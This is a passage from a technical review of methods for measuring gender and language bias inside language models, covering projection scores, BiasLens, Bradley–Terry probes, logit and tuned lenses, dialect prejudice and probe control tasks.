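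This baseline is rather easy to beat, though, because hidden states vary much more along some directions than others. A direction fitted to any real property of jobs, such as indoor versus outdoor work, would probably spread the professions further than a random one. Bouchouchi and colleagues partly address this problem by applying the gender direction to months, languages, diseases and colours, which should differ little in gender. These categories scored about as low as random directions did, while professions and sports scored well above them, so the gender direction doesn't spread out every list of words.

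The control categories can't rule out the influence of another property that correlates with gender across professions. For example, nurses and electricians also differ in whether they mostly look after people or handle equipment. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how models and people place 360 words on 32 scales, and concluded that the models' internal geometry reflects the structure of human meanings, in which many features are correlated. A gender direction may therefore overlap with directions for warmth or strength. A tester could fit a direction for caring work, remove it from the gender direction, and see how much of the spread among professions remains.

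Despite these problems, projections do correlate with human judgments. *Semantic projection* (2018) projected ordinary word vectors onto lines such as small to large, and found a median correlation of 0.47 with human ratings across 52 combinations of category and feature. The median fell to 0.18 when only the "large" end of each line was used, and to zero with only the "small" end. This supports fitting a gender direction from both women and men, as the projection score does.

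### The person or the word

In "My friend is a nurse", the last token usually belongs to the word "nurse". A female projection at that token might mean that the model represents the friend as a woman, or only that it associates the word "nurse" with women.

There is good evidence that word associations influence a model's guess about a person's gender even when they have nothing to do with that person. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) had nine models state the likely gender of a person in sentences covering 124 stereotypically gendered concepts. In one version the person engaged with the concept ("Someone shopped at a cosmetics store"), and in the other the concept was just part of the scene ("Someone walked past a cosmetics store"). When a female-associated concept was just part of the scene, the share of female answers rose from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all concepts, those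 in the scene shifted answers towards the stereotype 73% as much as those the person engaged with.

They found much the same in the next-word probabilities of the four base models, which had no instruction tuning. A concept in the scene multiplied the odds of the stereotyped pronoun by about 1.9 on average, and a concept the person engaged with multiplied them by about 2.2. On a log scale, the first effect is 81% of the second.

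Chen and colleagues measured outputs, so their results don't directly show what a projection measures. But the results make it risky to describe the projection score as the model's belief about the friend. A tester could compare "My friend is a nurse" with "My friend walked past a nurse". If both have the same projection, the score reflects the word "nurse" rather than a belief about the friend. The score would still be useful, because these associations evidently affect what a model writes about people mentioned near the word.

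### BiasLens

The projection score needs a list of neutral sentences for each category. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2025) introduces BiasLens, a method designed to work for any concept without such a list. BiasLens gives each concept its own vector and compares the vectors. For gender bias about doctors, the target concept is "doctor" and the two reference concepts are "male" and "female".

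The researcher has GPT-4o write 150 short sentences about each concept, collects 150 pieces of random web text, and fits a classifier at every layer to get the concept activation vector.

The second step uses one neutral prompt, such as "Identified as". While the model processes it, BiasLens adds the concept's vector to the hidden state at each layer, in steps of length one, until that layer's classifier gives the concept a probability of at least 0.999. BiasLens then passes the final hidden states with and without the added concept through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features have a meaning that people can name, such as "food". BiasLens scales both lists of features to length one and subtracts the original list from the altered one. The result, C, represents the concept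 by the features it changed.

Finally, the bias score compares the angles between these vectors:

bias = | cos(C(doctor), C(male)) − cos(C(doctor), C(female)) |

The BiasLens score is similar to the projection score. If all three vectors have length one, the difference inside the bars equals C(doctor) · (C(male) − C(female)), the dot product of the doctor vector with the vector from female to male. The main differences are that BiasLens works with autoencoder features and discards the sign, so a score of 0.2 could mean that "doctor" is closer to "male" or closer to "female".

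Gao and colleagues report rank correlations above 0.85 with established measures of biased behaviour. Those measures concerned sentiment in reviews, however, not gender. The targets were six topics (food, service and price in Yelp reviews, and acting, comedy and music in film reviews), and the reference concepts were "positive" and "negative". The models had to classify reviews as positive or negative, and the researchers computed four metrics for each topic:

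- The F1 gap is the difference in classification quality between positive and negative reviews.
- Equal opportunity difference is the gap in the share of positive reviews that the model recognises, between reviews that mention the topic and reviews that don't.
- Individual fairness measures how far the sentiment of the model's output moves when only the positive or negative context in a sentence template changes.
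- Group fairness measures how far the output's sentiment for each group differs from the overall distribution.

The rank correlations between BiasLens and these metrics varied a great deal:

| Model | F1 gap | Equal opportunity | Individual fairness | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | −0.94 | −0.71 | 1.00 |

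Only four of the 12 correlations exceed 0.85, and each is based on six topics. Two unrelated rankings of six items have a correlation of 0.94 or higher about once in 120 tries, so the F1 results on the Gemma models are probably not due to chance. But the F1 gaps on Gemma 2 2B were between 0.013 and 0.031, with 2,000 reviews per topic, and a different sample could easily have changed their order. On Llama, equal opportunity and group fairness gave nearly opposite rankings (a correlation of −0.94), so no score could have agreed with both. None of the three models was instruction-tuned.

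For gender, Gao and colleagues compared BiasLens with two other measures on 40 occupations. The first, the sentence association test, compares how closely sentences about an occupation resemble sentences about men and sentences about women. Its correlation with BiasLens was 0.79 for Gemma 2 2B, 0.73 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.42 for Llama. The second used the perplexity of versions of the same sentence with male and female pronouns, where perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to the model. Its correlations with BiasLens were lower, from 0.15 to 0.49.

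The correlations with the association test are less convincing than they look, because they include only occupations with a p-value of at most 0.05. The published p-values are one-sided and are small only for occupations that lean male. Nurse and receptionist have p-values of 1.0 despite strong female associations, so the filter removes them. On Gemma 2 2B, it leaves 15 occupations, including carpenter and mechanic, none of which leans female, so the comparison can't show whether BiasLens works for occupations that do.

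On Gemma 2 2B, BiasLens gave all 40 occupations scores between 0.15 and 0.33, with accountant (0.30) above nurse (0.24). If some occupations were closer to "male" and others to "female", we would expect a few in between to score near zero. None did, so all 40 may lie on the same side. BiasLens would then mostly be measuring a lean they share, which the projection score removes. On Llama, 26 of the 40 occupations scored exactly zero, including nurse, hairdresser and carpenter, and the rest scored 0.0039 or 0.0078. These values are multiples of 1/256, so rounding in low-precision arithmetic has probably erased most of the differences.

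BiasLens is quick and can score pairs that nobody has built a test for. Gao and colleagues used it to look for bias in medicine. On Gemma 2 2B, surgery scored 0.113 when the reference pair was public and private insurance. It's hard to tell whether that is high without a baseline like the 200 random directions. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the result may depend on the single prompt used in the second step. At present, BiasLens is more useful for suggesting what to test than for measuring how biased a model is.

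### The Bradley–Terry probe

An older design tests whether a model represents one group more favourably than another. To study models that decline to answer this question directly, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, trained a probe on harmless comparisons the models would answer, then applied it to comparisons between social groups.

The prompt told the model not to be prejudiced and then asked which of two words was more positive. The researchers took the hidden state at each word, h(a) and h(b), and fitted a vector θ so that

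P(a is more positive than b) = exp(θ · h(a)) / (exp(θ · h(a)) + exp(θ · h(b)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use to rank players from the results of their matches. Each word gets a strength θ · h, and the probability that one word wins against another depends only on the difference between their strengths. If "happy" has a strength of 1.5 and "sad" has 0.5, the probability that "happy" wins is about 0.73. The method suits relative comparisons, such as comparisons between numbers, where six is larger than one but smaller than nine.

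Tang and colleagues trained separate probes to distinguish moral from immoral actions, positive from negative emotions, and larger from smaller numbers in 13 models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. For seven models, the labels were the models' own answers. The other six couldn't answer reliably enough, so the researchers used the obvious human labels. The probes made 27% fewer errors than a standard association test based on cosine similarity.

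To study gender, Tang and colleagues put "female" and "male" in front of 100 careers and counted how often the probe ranked a female version above a male one. The female versions ranked higher in 46% to 62% of the comparisons, depending on the model, and they count eight of the 13 models as favouring women. The projection score measures a different bias. A model could represent "female CEO" and "male CEO" equally favourably and still associate an unspecified CEO with men.

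The gender bias score is valid only if a probe trained to tell happy from sad still measures preference when it compares women with men. Tang and colleagues tested transfer between the harmless tasks, for instance by using a probe trained on emotions to judge actions or numbers. Accuracy reached 93%, compared with 91% for the association test, which suggests that the probes all detect some general quality of being "more positive". But nobody can calculate their accuracy at comparing genders because, unlike the three harmless tasks, choosing between "female CEO" and "male CEO" has no correct answer.

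One phrase also wins almost every comparison, because θ · h(a) and θ · h(b) are almost never exactly equal. Any systematic difference between two groups of phrases can therefore push the win rate away from 50%, even if it has nothing to do with preference. Here every phrase in one group contains "female" and every phrase in the other contains "male". If the word "female" shifts all the hidden states in a similar way, even a random θ will often give one group a higher win rate. Tang and colleagues don't compare their win rates with those of random directions, so it's unclear how unusual 46% or 62% would be for a random direction.

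They consider whether the probe might line up with the social groups by chance, and reply that the fitting procedure always arrives at the same θ. This makes the result repeatable, but the same θ could be misleading every time. Their significance test is also weak. Pairing 100 careers with another 100 gives 10,000 comparisons, and a win rate of 51% would be significant if these were independent, but they all reuse the same 200 phrases and the same two gender words.

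The best support for the transfer comes from GPT-J, an older model that others had trained further on a far-right forum of the website 4chan. After this training, its win rate fell from 57.7% to 46.0% for female careers and from 71.3% to 44.7% for left-wing against right-wing ideologies. Both changes are in the direction one would expect from the forum's content, which would be a coincidence if the probe measured nothing relevant. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests the transferred probe can detect a change in attitude between two versions of a model. The evidence that a particular model favours women or men is much weaker.

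### The model's guess about its user

The sentences so far have been about a friend or people in general, but a model may also represent the user's gender. For example, "I work as a nurse" is an indirect cue to the user's gender, unlike "My neighbour is a nurse".

In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) trained probes for this kind of guess. They wrote 2,500 prompts in which a user states their gender, race and class, and added 500 ordinary questions that disclose nothing. The disclosure prompts also mention someone with different attributes, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich", so that the probe has to learn which attributes are the user's. They translated a quarter of the prompts into ten other languages. The probes were logistic regressions on the last token's hidden state. Their AUCs were 0.990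 to 0.999 on the three larger models (14 to 24 billion parameters) and 0.921 on OLMo2-1B.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then applied the probes to messages that didn't state the user's gender. When users of Magistral, the largest of the four models, gave only a first name, the probe predicted the name's usual gender in US census data with an AUC of 0.989. For 50 occupations, each in 25 different messages, the probe's output followed the actual share of women in the job, with rank correlations of 0.79 for Magistral, 0.82 for GPT-OSS and 0.87 for Qwen3. The models' gender estimates roughly match the US labour market, so they are reasonable on average but wrong for people such as male nurses, whose gender is in the minority in their job. The estimates may also partly reflect word associations, as with the friend. Messages about a neighbour's occupation would help to separate these associations from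 estimates of the user's gender.

The model's guess about a user's gender may affect the advice it gives. GPT-5 refused more than 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman". But when its stored notes about the user mentioned a sport, it gave advice, and its choice between a stereotypically male and a stereotypically female job varied with the sport's gender association. The researchers couldn't read GPT-5's hidden states, so the link to an internal guess is an inference from the open models. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives more direct evidence of such a link. It measures how far a cue moves the hidden states at selected layers and finds that this distance correlates with the change in the model's recommendations.

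There is also reason to doubt that probes trained on explicit statements work in real conversations. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, trained probes for 13 user attributes on prompts with explicit cues, in three instruction-tuned models. The probes had F1 scores of 0.98 to 0.99 on similar prompts but 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, where probes trained on such conversations reached 0.70 to 0.72. The natural-conversation scores measure agreement with the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user. All the scores are averages over attributes with up to six possible values, and probes for gender alone may do better. Still, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's near-perfect AUCs come from the kind of prompt on which such probes do best, and the two researchers leave open how far their results extend to ordinary users.

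A probe's reading can also differ from the model's stated guess. For Magistral, the race probe separated typically Black from typically White surnames with an AUC of 0.984. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) had Llama 3.1 state the user's race, and the model identified Black users from their names in only 4.7% to 11.2% of cases, compared with 99.4% when users had stated their race. Both results could hold for a single model, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A probe can rank every typically Black surname above every typically White one even if the model's best guess for all of them is "White". Likewise, a high AUC for gender shows that the model's hidden states distinguish Emily from Jack, but not whether the model would call either of them a woman.

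## Measuring which language a model favours internally

The gender scores compare where different sentences fall along one direction. For language, researchers usually estimate a hidden state's latent language, meaning which of several languages it most resembles. The three common methods for doing this can give different results for the same hidden state.

### Three ways to assign a language to a hidden state

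The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, treats an intermediate hidden state as if it came from the last layer and turns it into next-token probabilities early:

p = softmax(U · norm(h))

Here h is the hidden state at some layer, norm is the rescaling that the model applies after its last layer, and each row of U is the stored vector for one token. Softmax turns the dot products, or logits, into probabilities.

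To convert token probabilities into language shares, researchers often use prompts with one obvious answer, such as a request to translate the French word "fleur" into Chinese. Suppose that at some layer the lens gives a probability of 0.30 to tokens that can begin "flower", 0.15 to the Chinese word and 0.05 to "fleur". The shares are then 60% English, 30% Chinese and 10% French, excluding the other 0.50, which went to unrelated tokens. A layer that gave the three words 0.0030, 0.0015 and 0.0005 would have the same shares, so researchers should also report the raw probabilities. For ordinary text, which has no single right continuation, they can generate a few words from the intermediate state and run a language-identification program on them.

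The output layer learned to read final hidden states, and earlier ones may have a different arrangement. The tuned lens therefore corrects the state first:

h′ = A h + b

The researcher fits the matrix A and the vector b separately for each layer, so that h′ is as close as possible to the final hidden state or leads to the same predictions. This makes the decoded words more sensible, but it can also remove evidence of which language the model favours internally. If the model is about to answer in Chinese, its final state is Chinese, and the correction may turn an English-like state from an earlier layer into a Chinese one.

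A Gaussian mixture doesn't use the output layer at all. Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, introduced this approach to latent language. The researcher runs texts in each candidate language through the model and describes the hidden states for each language at a given layer as a cloud of points, with a mean μ and a covariance C. The estimated probability of language ℓ for a new hidden state is

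q(ℓ) = N(h; μ(ℓ), C(ℓ)) / sum over all languages k of N(h; μ(k), C(k))

where N is the density of a language's cloud at the point h. In one dimension, suppose the English cloud has its mean at 0 and the French cloud at 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. A hidden state at 1 is English with a probability of 98%, and a state at 2 is equally likely to be either. A state at 10 is French with near certainty, even though it lies six standard deviations from the French mean. The mixture can therefore give a confident label to a state that doesn't resemble any of its languages.

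### Dominance, entropy and pivot rate

Each method produces a list of probabilities q, one for each candidate language, which researchers summarise in several ways. Suppose a French prompt gives 0.7 for English, 0.2 for French and 0.1 for Spanish. The dominance is the largest probability, 0.7. The entropy, −Σ q log q, measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is 0.80 in this example, and would be 0 if one language had probability 1 and 1.10 if all three were equally likely.

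The pivot rate is the share of prompts whose top language differs from the language of the prompt. This example counts as a pivot, but so would a near tie with 0.34 for English and 0.33 for each of the others. A stricter version counts a pivot only if the top language also has a probability of at least 0.6.

These definitions come from *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026). Shani and Basirat use "dominance" for the average probability that one language receives on texts in all the other languages. A French prompt that the mixture confidently labels French has high dominance by the first definition but adds nothing to the dominance of English by the second, so dominance scores from the two papers aren't comparable.

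### The case for an English-centred interior

Much of the evidence that models "think in English" goes back to Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*. They applied the logit lens to Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English. They had the model translate a word, repeat a word or fill a gap in a sentence, and chose answers that clearly belonged to one language.

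When the answer was Chinese, the lens found neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the probability of the English word rose sharply. The Chinese word overtook it only near the end. In the largest, 80-layer model, the English word was more probable from layer 41 to layer 70. The pattern was similar in all three sizes of Llama 2 and also appeared with German, French and Russian, though it was weaker when the model only had to repeat a word.

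Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. This is a more limited conclusion than that the model translates into English and back, although the results look like translation. They measured how closely the hidden states aligned with the vectors that the output layer uses. Until layer 70, the alignment was only about 20% of that of a typical token vector, so the lens missed much of what the states contained.

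Tokenisation may add to the effect. In the repetition task, the Chinese word appeared as early as the English one. All the Chinese words in the test were single tokens, but only 13% of the Russian words were. A model may rely less on English-like states when it has a single token for the word in the other language.

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) tested whole sentences rather than single words. They had four models with 27 billion or more parameters write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the decoded hidden states. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English first, but small grammatical words such as "du" and "le" did not. For Mandarin, the share of words with an English equivalent in the hidden states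 was 71% in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, the model with the most training languages. For the European languages, part of the effect is uncertain because some words, such as "water" in Dutch, are spelled the same in English.

Schut and colleagues also tested whether the English-like states affect the output. They computed a steering vector for a topic, such as animals, from example sentences and added a multiple of it to the hidden states while the model wrote in a language other than English. They counted steering as successful if the target word appeared in a coherent sentence. Vectors from English sentences generally worked best, even better than those from the language the model was writing in. They argue that vectors from all languages would work about equally well if the model's concepts were independent of language.

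The steering result is stronger evidence than decoded words alone, but English vectors might work better because the model represents English text more consistently, so the same number of sentences would give a cleaner vector. The same study found considerable sharing between languages. Vectors for the same topic in different languages pointed in similar directions, especially in the early middle layers. When the researchers blended the hidden states for "capital of Canada" in English and Dutch, accuracy was roughly between the levels for the two languages, although the models tended to answer in English.

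Evidence from word order suggests that Llama 3 8B doesn't compose an English phrase and then translate it literally. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) applied the logit lens to translations from German into French. In French, the noun in "red apple" comes first ("pomme rouge"). Where the French noun was due, the model's middle layers favoured the English word "apple" over "red", so the word was English but the order was already French. Results were similar for Aya Expanse, but there was no sign of an English stage in mGPT, a smaller model whose training text had no dominant language.

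### What the three probes find in the same hidden states

All the evidence for English-like states so far depends heavily on the logit lens. Bayazit and colleagues compared the logit lens with the other two probes on the same hidden states, in up to 27 languages and up to 12 models, most of which had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

They started with words with known translations. When Llama-2-7B translated between two languages other than English, the English word often kept a fairly high probability across the layers. That probability was lower in Aya-23-8B and lower still in Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the three, where the target language also became dominant at an earlier layer. This supports the finding of Wendler and colleagues for Llama 2 but suggests it holds less strongly for models with more balanced training.

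The probes' results differed more clearly on exam questions in ten non-English languages. The logit lens gave English much more weight than it had in the translation task. The tuned lens moved probability towards the language of the question. Compared with the logit lens, the mixture also gave that language more weight and English less, especially between half and three quarters of the way through the model. The difference was greatest for moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1-8B. In Apertus, both the logit lens and the mixture gave English little weight in the late layers, but the mixture sometimes gave a third language more weight than the language of the question.

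The mixture's results also differed between models. In Llama 2, pivots went both to English and to other languages. Aya-23 had a temporary rise in pivots to English, while nearly all pivots in Apertus-8B went to other languages. In OLMo-2, whose training centred on English, the mixture confidently assigned most states to one language at almost every layer. Yet OLMo-2's rate of confident pivots under the logit lens was moderate and rose slowly during training. So a model can keep its languages well separated while its states decode as English fairly often.

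The subject of the questions made little difference to these patterns. Adding more candidate languages lowered dominance and raised the pivot rate, as expected when more languages share the probability. Bayazit and colleagues also examined versions of OLMo-2 and Apertus saved at different points in training, and the logit lens and the mixture rarely identified the same language at any point. Instruction tuning produced little systematic change, although they had expected it to increase the weight of English because instruction data is often less multilingual than other training text. The disagreement between probes therefore applies to instruction-tuned models too.

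The mixture and the logit lens can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a model converted every French sentence into an English-like state and added a small tag that meant "French". The mixture would label those states French, because it gets its labels from the language of the input text, but the logit lens would probably decode English words from them. A low English probability from the mixture is therefore weak evidence against an English-centred interior. A high English probability from the logit lens is also limited evidence for one, since it concerns only the part of the state that the output layer can read.

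The mixture can also overstate how much languages overlap. A covariance in thousands of dimensions is hard to estimate from 100 prompts per language, so Bayazit and colleagues first kept only the directions that accounted for 98% of the variance in the hidden states. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, show that this step can discard the directions that separate languages. In some models, two directions held 98% of the variance at the layers where a mixture found the most overlap between languages. A linear probe for language did no better than chance in those two directions, but reached 96–99% accuracy in the discarded ones.

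Neither paper tests whether this happened in the models that Bayazit and colleagues studied. If it did, some of the early mixing they report could be an artefact. It couldn't explain all their results, because a mixture without any language information wouldn't favour the language of the question in later layers. A tester can check for this by reporting how many directions remain and whether a linear probe can still tell the languages apart in them.

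Shani and Basirat also found reason to doubt that one language dominates inside a model. In two small multilingual models, mGPT and BLOOM, their mixture model assigned most tokens to the right language, even in the middle layers, where the languages overlapped most. Misassigned tokens went to Hindi slightly more often than to other languages, including English. They think this may be due to punctuation in Hindi's script or to the training data. Such a small lean doesn't show that the models think in Hindi, and a small lean towards English from the same method should be interpreted just as carefully.

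The evidence therefore supports only a narrower version of the claim that models think in English. In models trained mostly on English text, concepts in the middle layers are often easier to decode as English words than as words in the prompt's language, and English steering vectors work well across languages. The evidence doesn't show that these models form English sentences internally, and the advantage for English is much weaker in some multilingual models. Latent language also has no correct answer to check a probe against, so any figure for it should be reported with the name of the probe used.

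### Which document a model relies on

*Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (Östling and Kurfalı, 2026) tested the second kind of language bias, a preference between languages, by giving 12 models collections of news articles that contradicted each other. One article might name John Delcroft as the original singer of an invented band, while another in a different language named John Ashwren. The researchers asked each model who the singer was, then swapped the languages of the two articles and asked again. If the model gave the name from the Chinese article both times, they counted a win for Chinese.

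The models almost never mentioned the contradiction. GPT-5.2 gave a single name in all 2,400 queries on collections of about 1,000 words, and in 2,385 of 2,400 on collections of about 25,000 words. The prompt asked for only a name, but most contradictions still went unmentioned when the researchers removed that instruction.

To estimate the average preference across models and question languages, the researchers used log-odds. A value of 0 means that two languages win equally often, and a value of 2 means that the first wins about seven times as often as the second. These are the 95% intervals for each pair:

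| Preference | About 1,000 words | About 25,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese over Russian | 2.53 to 3.96 | 2.54 to 4.17 |
| English over Russian | 2.68 to 4.16 | 2.01 to 3.64 |
| German over Russian | 2.43 to 3.81 | 1.74 to 3.36 |
| Turkish over Russian | 2.33 to 3.72 | 2.39 to 4.12 |
| English over German | 0.91 to 2.33 | −0.79 to 0.62 |
| English over Turkish | 0.67 to 1.98 | −0.97 to 0.44 |
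| Chinese over English | −0.66 to 0.61 | −0.04 to 1.28 |
| Chinese over German | −0.27 to 1.05 | 0.11 to 1.52 |
| Chinese over Turkish | −0.14 to 1.16 | −0.27 to 1.16 |
| German over Turkish | −0.07 to 1.24 | −0.88 to 0.60 |

The bias against Russian is the clearest result. When language decided between English and Russian in the long collections, English won an estimated 88% to 97% of cases. However, language determined the answer in less than 10% of tests for every pair of languages in these collections, and other factors, such as the form of the names, mattered more.

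English-centred internal processing doesn't predict this pattern well. English did better than German and Turkish in the short collections, but it had no clear advantage over either in the long ones, where Chinese tended to do best. Poor comprehension doesn't explain the bias against Russian, because the models could find facts in collections written entirely in Russian. Its non-Latin script doesn't explain the bias either, since Chinese also has one. Models from China showed a weak bias against English that Western models didn't share, but otherwise the two groups had similar preferences.

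Several models also preferred the article in the same language as the question, and GPT-5-nano chose the Russian article almost only when the question was in Russian. Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2025) also found in *Faux Polyglot* that models favour sources in the language of the query. If a tester asks every question in English, a model that favours the language of the question could therefore appear to favour English itself. Östling and Kurfalı used the lowest reasoning setting, so their results may not hold for models that reason at length before they answer.

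### English constructions in other languages

English can also affect how a model phrases things in another language. In French one says "Je joue du violoncelle", literally "I play of the cello". "Je joue le violoncelle" copies the English construction and sounds wrong. Nakai, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *I play of the cello*, built 5,583 pairs of this kind in seven languages, with a native and a transferred construction in each pair, and tested which sentence 39 models found more probable. They scored each sentence S with

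SLOR(S) = (log p(S) − log p₀(S)) / length of S

where p(S) is the model's probability for the sentence and p₀(S) is the probability one would expect from the frequency of its words alone. This prevents a model from appearing to prefer a sentence just because it is shorter or has commoner words. A model fails on a pair if the transferred construction has the higher score.

Models generally failed less often in English than in the other languages. This could be because they are better at English, so the researchers also compared native Japanese constructions with constructions borrowed into Japanese from English and five other languages. The constructions in each pair had the same meaning, and a native speaker's preferences were equally strong across pairs. The models' preference for the Japanese construction was often weaker when the alternative came from English. This is better evidence of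 English influence than the failure rates, though it covers only one language.

Larger models did little better than smaller ones, and instruction tuning also had little effect. The same pairs were easy or difficult for models with English-centred training, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.84 between them. Their correlations with models that focus on other languages were lower, at about 0.36 to 0.64. This suggests that the training text is the cause. Nakai and colleagues note that the text may include many literal translations from English. A model could then learn to prefer the unnatural constructions directly from French or Japanese pages, without having English-like hidden states.

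### Whether latent language predicts these behaviours

None of these studies connects a latent-language score to the document a model relies on or to its use of English constructions. Östling and Kurfalı, like Nakai and colleagues, examined only outputs and probabilities. Bayazit and colleagues leave open whether disagreement between probes predicts any failure in behaviour.

The nearest attempt, *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025), compared how consistently models kept to one latent language with how accurate they were. The researchers gave three models translation tasks and questions about geography and culture, and added increasing amounts of English, Japanese or Chinese text to disturb the latent language. They used the logit lens to score each model's consistency in the second half of its layers. If consistency helped, accuracy should have fallen as the latent language became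 less stable.

Higher instability went with lower accuracy only in some conditions. For English questions with added English text, the correlation between instability and accuracy was −0.97 in LLM-jp-3, as expected, but +0.98 in Gemma 3. Each correlation is weak evidence by itself, because it is based on five points, one for each amount of added text, and Gemma's instability scores all rounded to 0.02. The researchers conclude that a model doesn't always need a consistent latent language to perform well, partly because the models adapt to the target language near the final layers.

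Another internal measure is more clearly linked to behaviour. Holmström and colleagues measured how often the nearest neighbours of a token's hidden state come from other languages. Across 21 base models, this overlap had a rank correlation of 0.90 with performance on tasks in other languages after training on English examples, and the two remained correlated after controls for model size and family. But the measure describes how thoroughly a model mixes its languages, not which one it favours, so it can't predict whether a model will rely more on an English document than a Russian one.

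The conflicting-documents test would suit a direct comparison because swapping the languages leaves the facts unchanged. A researcher could apply all three probes to an open model's hidden states at the two names and check whether any score predicts which name the model gives. Until someone does this, a high English score from a probe only describes the model's internal states and shouldn't count as evidence that the model treats other languages unfairly. Whether adding a language direction changes the language of the answer is a separate question about control.

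### Dialect prejudice

The third sense of language bias concerns how a model judges speakers of a dialect. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, compared African American English with Standard American English in five models or model families, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge the same speaker in two language varieties. Each prompt quoted a text, without mentioning race, and asked for a description of the person who said it. One version might use "be" for a habit, as in "she be working", and the other "she's usually working".

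For each adjective x, they averaged the following score over the pairs of texts:

log [P(x | African American English) / P(x | Standard American English)]

A positive score means that the model associates the adjective more with speakers of African American English. The adjectives GPT-4 associated most strongly with these speakers included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "loud". When the researchers asked directly about Black people, GPT-4's top adjectives included "passionate" and "intelligent". Asking about the group by name would therefore have missed the prejudice.

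The difference also affected hypothetical decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In invented criminal trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, they convicted 68.7% of these speakers, compared with 62.1% of speakers of Standard American English. In murder cases, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment for 27.7% of African American English speakers and 22.8% of Standard American English speakers. Training on human feedback made the models' open statements about Black people more favourable but did not reduce their negative associations with African American English.

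Part of the effect could come from a bias against any non-standard English. To test this, the researchers also tried Appalachian and Indian English, which evoked the same stereotypes less strongly. All these results come from outputs, so they don't show how the models represent the speaker. But researchers can also use pairs of texts with the same meaning in two dialects as contrast pairs to fit a race direction without naming race in the text.

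## Checking that the probe reads the concept and has enough data

A high probe score may come from something that only accompanies the concept, such as particular words or sentence templates. Comparing the score with those of random directions doesn't rule this out, because a direction that tracks vocabulary would also score higher than random ones. A low score may come from a test that was too small, or had too few sentences that mention the concept, to detect anything.

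### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to find out how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorising words. They studied probes that use the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model, to predict whether each word in a sentence is a noun, a verb or another part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. These tags follow no rule of grammar, so a probe can predict them only by memorising the tag for each word. The difference between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

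selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network could have achieved almost the same accuracy on the real task by memorising words, so its 0.1-point lead there is weak evidence that it is the better probe. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its real-task accuracy by only 0.1 points.

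Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that linear probes can identify the input token very accurately in the earliest layers. A gender probe that works best in the first few layers may therefore mostly be recognising words like "woman".

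However, a control task can't fully separate what the probe learns from what the hidden states contain. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that one probe scored 74% on a control task of this kind, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that hidden states contain no information about random labels. Hidden states identify the word, so a probe can use them to look up any label attached to that word. Low selectivity is best taken as a warning that vocabulary could explain the result.

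Researchers can design controls for other confounds too. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicted whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would produce the right result when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by using position alone. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes had higher AUCs than the control probes, with an average lead of 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B. A tester could likewise shuffle gender labels within each profession. A probe that relied only on the profession would do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

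### Word counts as a baseline

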